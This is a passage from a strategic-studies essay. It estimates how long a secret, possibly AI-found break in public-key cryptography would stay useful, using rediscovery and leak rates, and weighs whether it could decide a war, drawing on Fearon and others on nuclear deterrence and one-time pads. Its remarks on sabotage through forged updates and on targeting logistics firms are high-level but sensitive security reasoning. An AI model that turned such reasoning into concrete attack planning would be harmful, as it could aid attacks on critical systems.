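| A few specialists know the method and few others are looking | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5 years |
| Several AI companies could find it, and migration has begun | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 year |
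| The same, with perfect security against leaks | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 13 months |
| The same as the second row, but half the finders keep quiet | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 17 months |

The break in the first row has an 82% chance of lasting a year, and the one in the second row has a 37% chance. Preventing every leak would extend the second by only about a month, because leaks are not the main threat to it. An agency holding the second break would gain more from discouraging other people's research, which is roughly what the NSA's reported proposals would do.

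A rediscovery rate of 0.05 is close to what RAND measured for software flaws. The rate of 0.6 may be too low for a weakness that AI can find. Mowshowitz's guess that downloadable Chinese models will repeat the discoveries in about 12 months implies a rate of about 1, which would cut the average life to under nine months. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography. That should reduce rediscovery by their customers and staff, but not by anyone using other models.

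If another party finds the same break and keeps it secret, the first owner can still read the victim's messages but is no longer the only one who can. If the victim finds the break, it can start replacing its systems and can also read the first owner's messages wherever both use the same cipher.

The formula assumes that a break ends when the victim hears of it, but a rival with old equipment may be unable to fix the weakness for years. With the second row's leak and rediscovery rates and no replacement, the break would stay secret for 17 months on average. If the rival needed ten years to buy new equipment, the attacker could keep reading its messages for most of a decade after that, although the rival would try to keep its most sensitive business off the weak links.

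A break used for sabotage will probably last less time than one used only to read messages, because each forgery gives the victim more evidence of the break.

How long a break lasts matters because it has to be still working when war starts. If war with a particular rival has a steady rate of 0.05 a year, or one in 20 years, a break that lasts five years on average has a 20% chance of still working when war comes, and one that lasts a year on average has about a 5% chance. A government that intends to start a war can avoid this problem by attacking while the break still works. Short-lived breaks are therefore worth much more to an aggressor than to a state that is waiting to be attacked, unless they help that state see the attack coming.

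### The case for a decisive break

A break is most likely to decide a war that is short, fought over limited territory, and started by the side that has the break. The attacker could follow the defender's preparations until the last day and then use forged updates to slow the response. If China attacked Taiwan, for example, American forces would depend partly on commercial ports, airlines and shipping companies to move supplies. Those companies' systems are likely to be easier targets than a warship's radio, and delaying supplies by a week or two might change the result.

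James Fearon, a political scientist, replies to Mitre and Predd in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He is sceptical about wonder weapons, but he writes that an AI able to find every intrusion in its owner's networks while disabling the enemy's command systems could greatly strengthen ordinary military operations, at least in the short run. He does not know whether that is realistic.

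One of Fearon's arguments for the limits of AI is weaker against a codebreaker. He imagines a general who privately tosses a coin to choose between routes of attack, and points out that no AI could predict the choice before the order goes out. But an enemy with a secret break can read the order once the general sends it, and may still have hours or days to respond.

### Nuclear weapons and hand-delivered keys

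Fearon mainly objects that nuclear weapons limit what any such advantage can win. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. A nuclear power that lost every battle because the enemy was reading its orders could still threaten the enemy's cities.

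To escape nuclear retaliation, the attacker would have to destroy or disable almost all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once. Reading the rival's messages might help it find missile launchers and submarines, but it would still have to hit them all in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. Fearon adds that disabling the command system would work only temporarily, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications recovered.

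He also doubts that the most important links would be readable. A state could protect its nuclear radio messages with both strong encryption and printed tables of random codes held only by the sender and receiver. A break in public-key cryptography would not affect those tables, but the state would have to avoid the Soviet mistake of printing the same page twice.

The nuclear argument is persuasive about the survival of a state such as the United States or China, but it does not apply to a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally. Fearon himself expects new technology to help states seize or hold less vital territory, and even a nuclear power could lose an island if it cared less about the island than the attacker did. The states most at risk of a decisive defeat are therefore those without nuclear protection that replace their encryption slowly.

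### What suspicion can do

A rival may react to a break that does not exist or that cannot do what the rival fears. Mitre warned the senators that beliefs about who could gain a first-mover advantage might become as important as the technology itself. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller discusses the most obvious danger, a preventive attack by a state that expects to fall hopelessly behind. Sarah Kreps, in her own chapter, thinks the risk is greatest when nobody can tell how far a rival has got.

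It takes little information to cause alarm, and the first week of December 2026 was a mild example. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that conflicting warnings about encryption had rattled markets that week, although nobody had shown that an attacker had read a single message.

Doubt about whether an attack would work can also make a government more cautious. Fearon points out that a commander who suspects intruders in the army's networks cannot tell whether a failure is the enemy's work or an ordinary fault. If both sides have this problem, both may hesitate to start a complicated operation. But a government that doubts its order to retaliate would get through may allow local commanders to launch without one, which would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

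The United States cannot calm such fears by denying that it has a break, because it would say the same if it had one. A worried rival can do more by protecting itself. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is dangerous, and that the United States should invest in the ability to withstand a rival's advances. A country that fears codebreaking can take the same approach, and protecting a few vital links is cheap. A launch order of 1,000 characters needs about 1,000 bytes of one-time key, so a courier can carry enough for a billion orders on a one-terabyte drive. The sender would also need some extra key to prove that nobody had altered the message.
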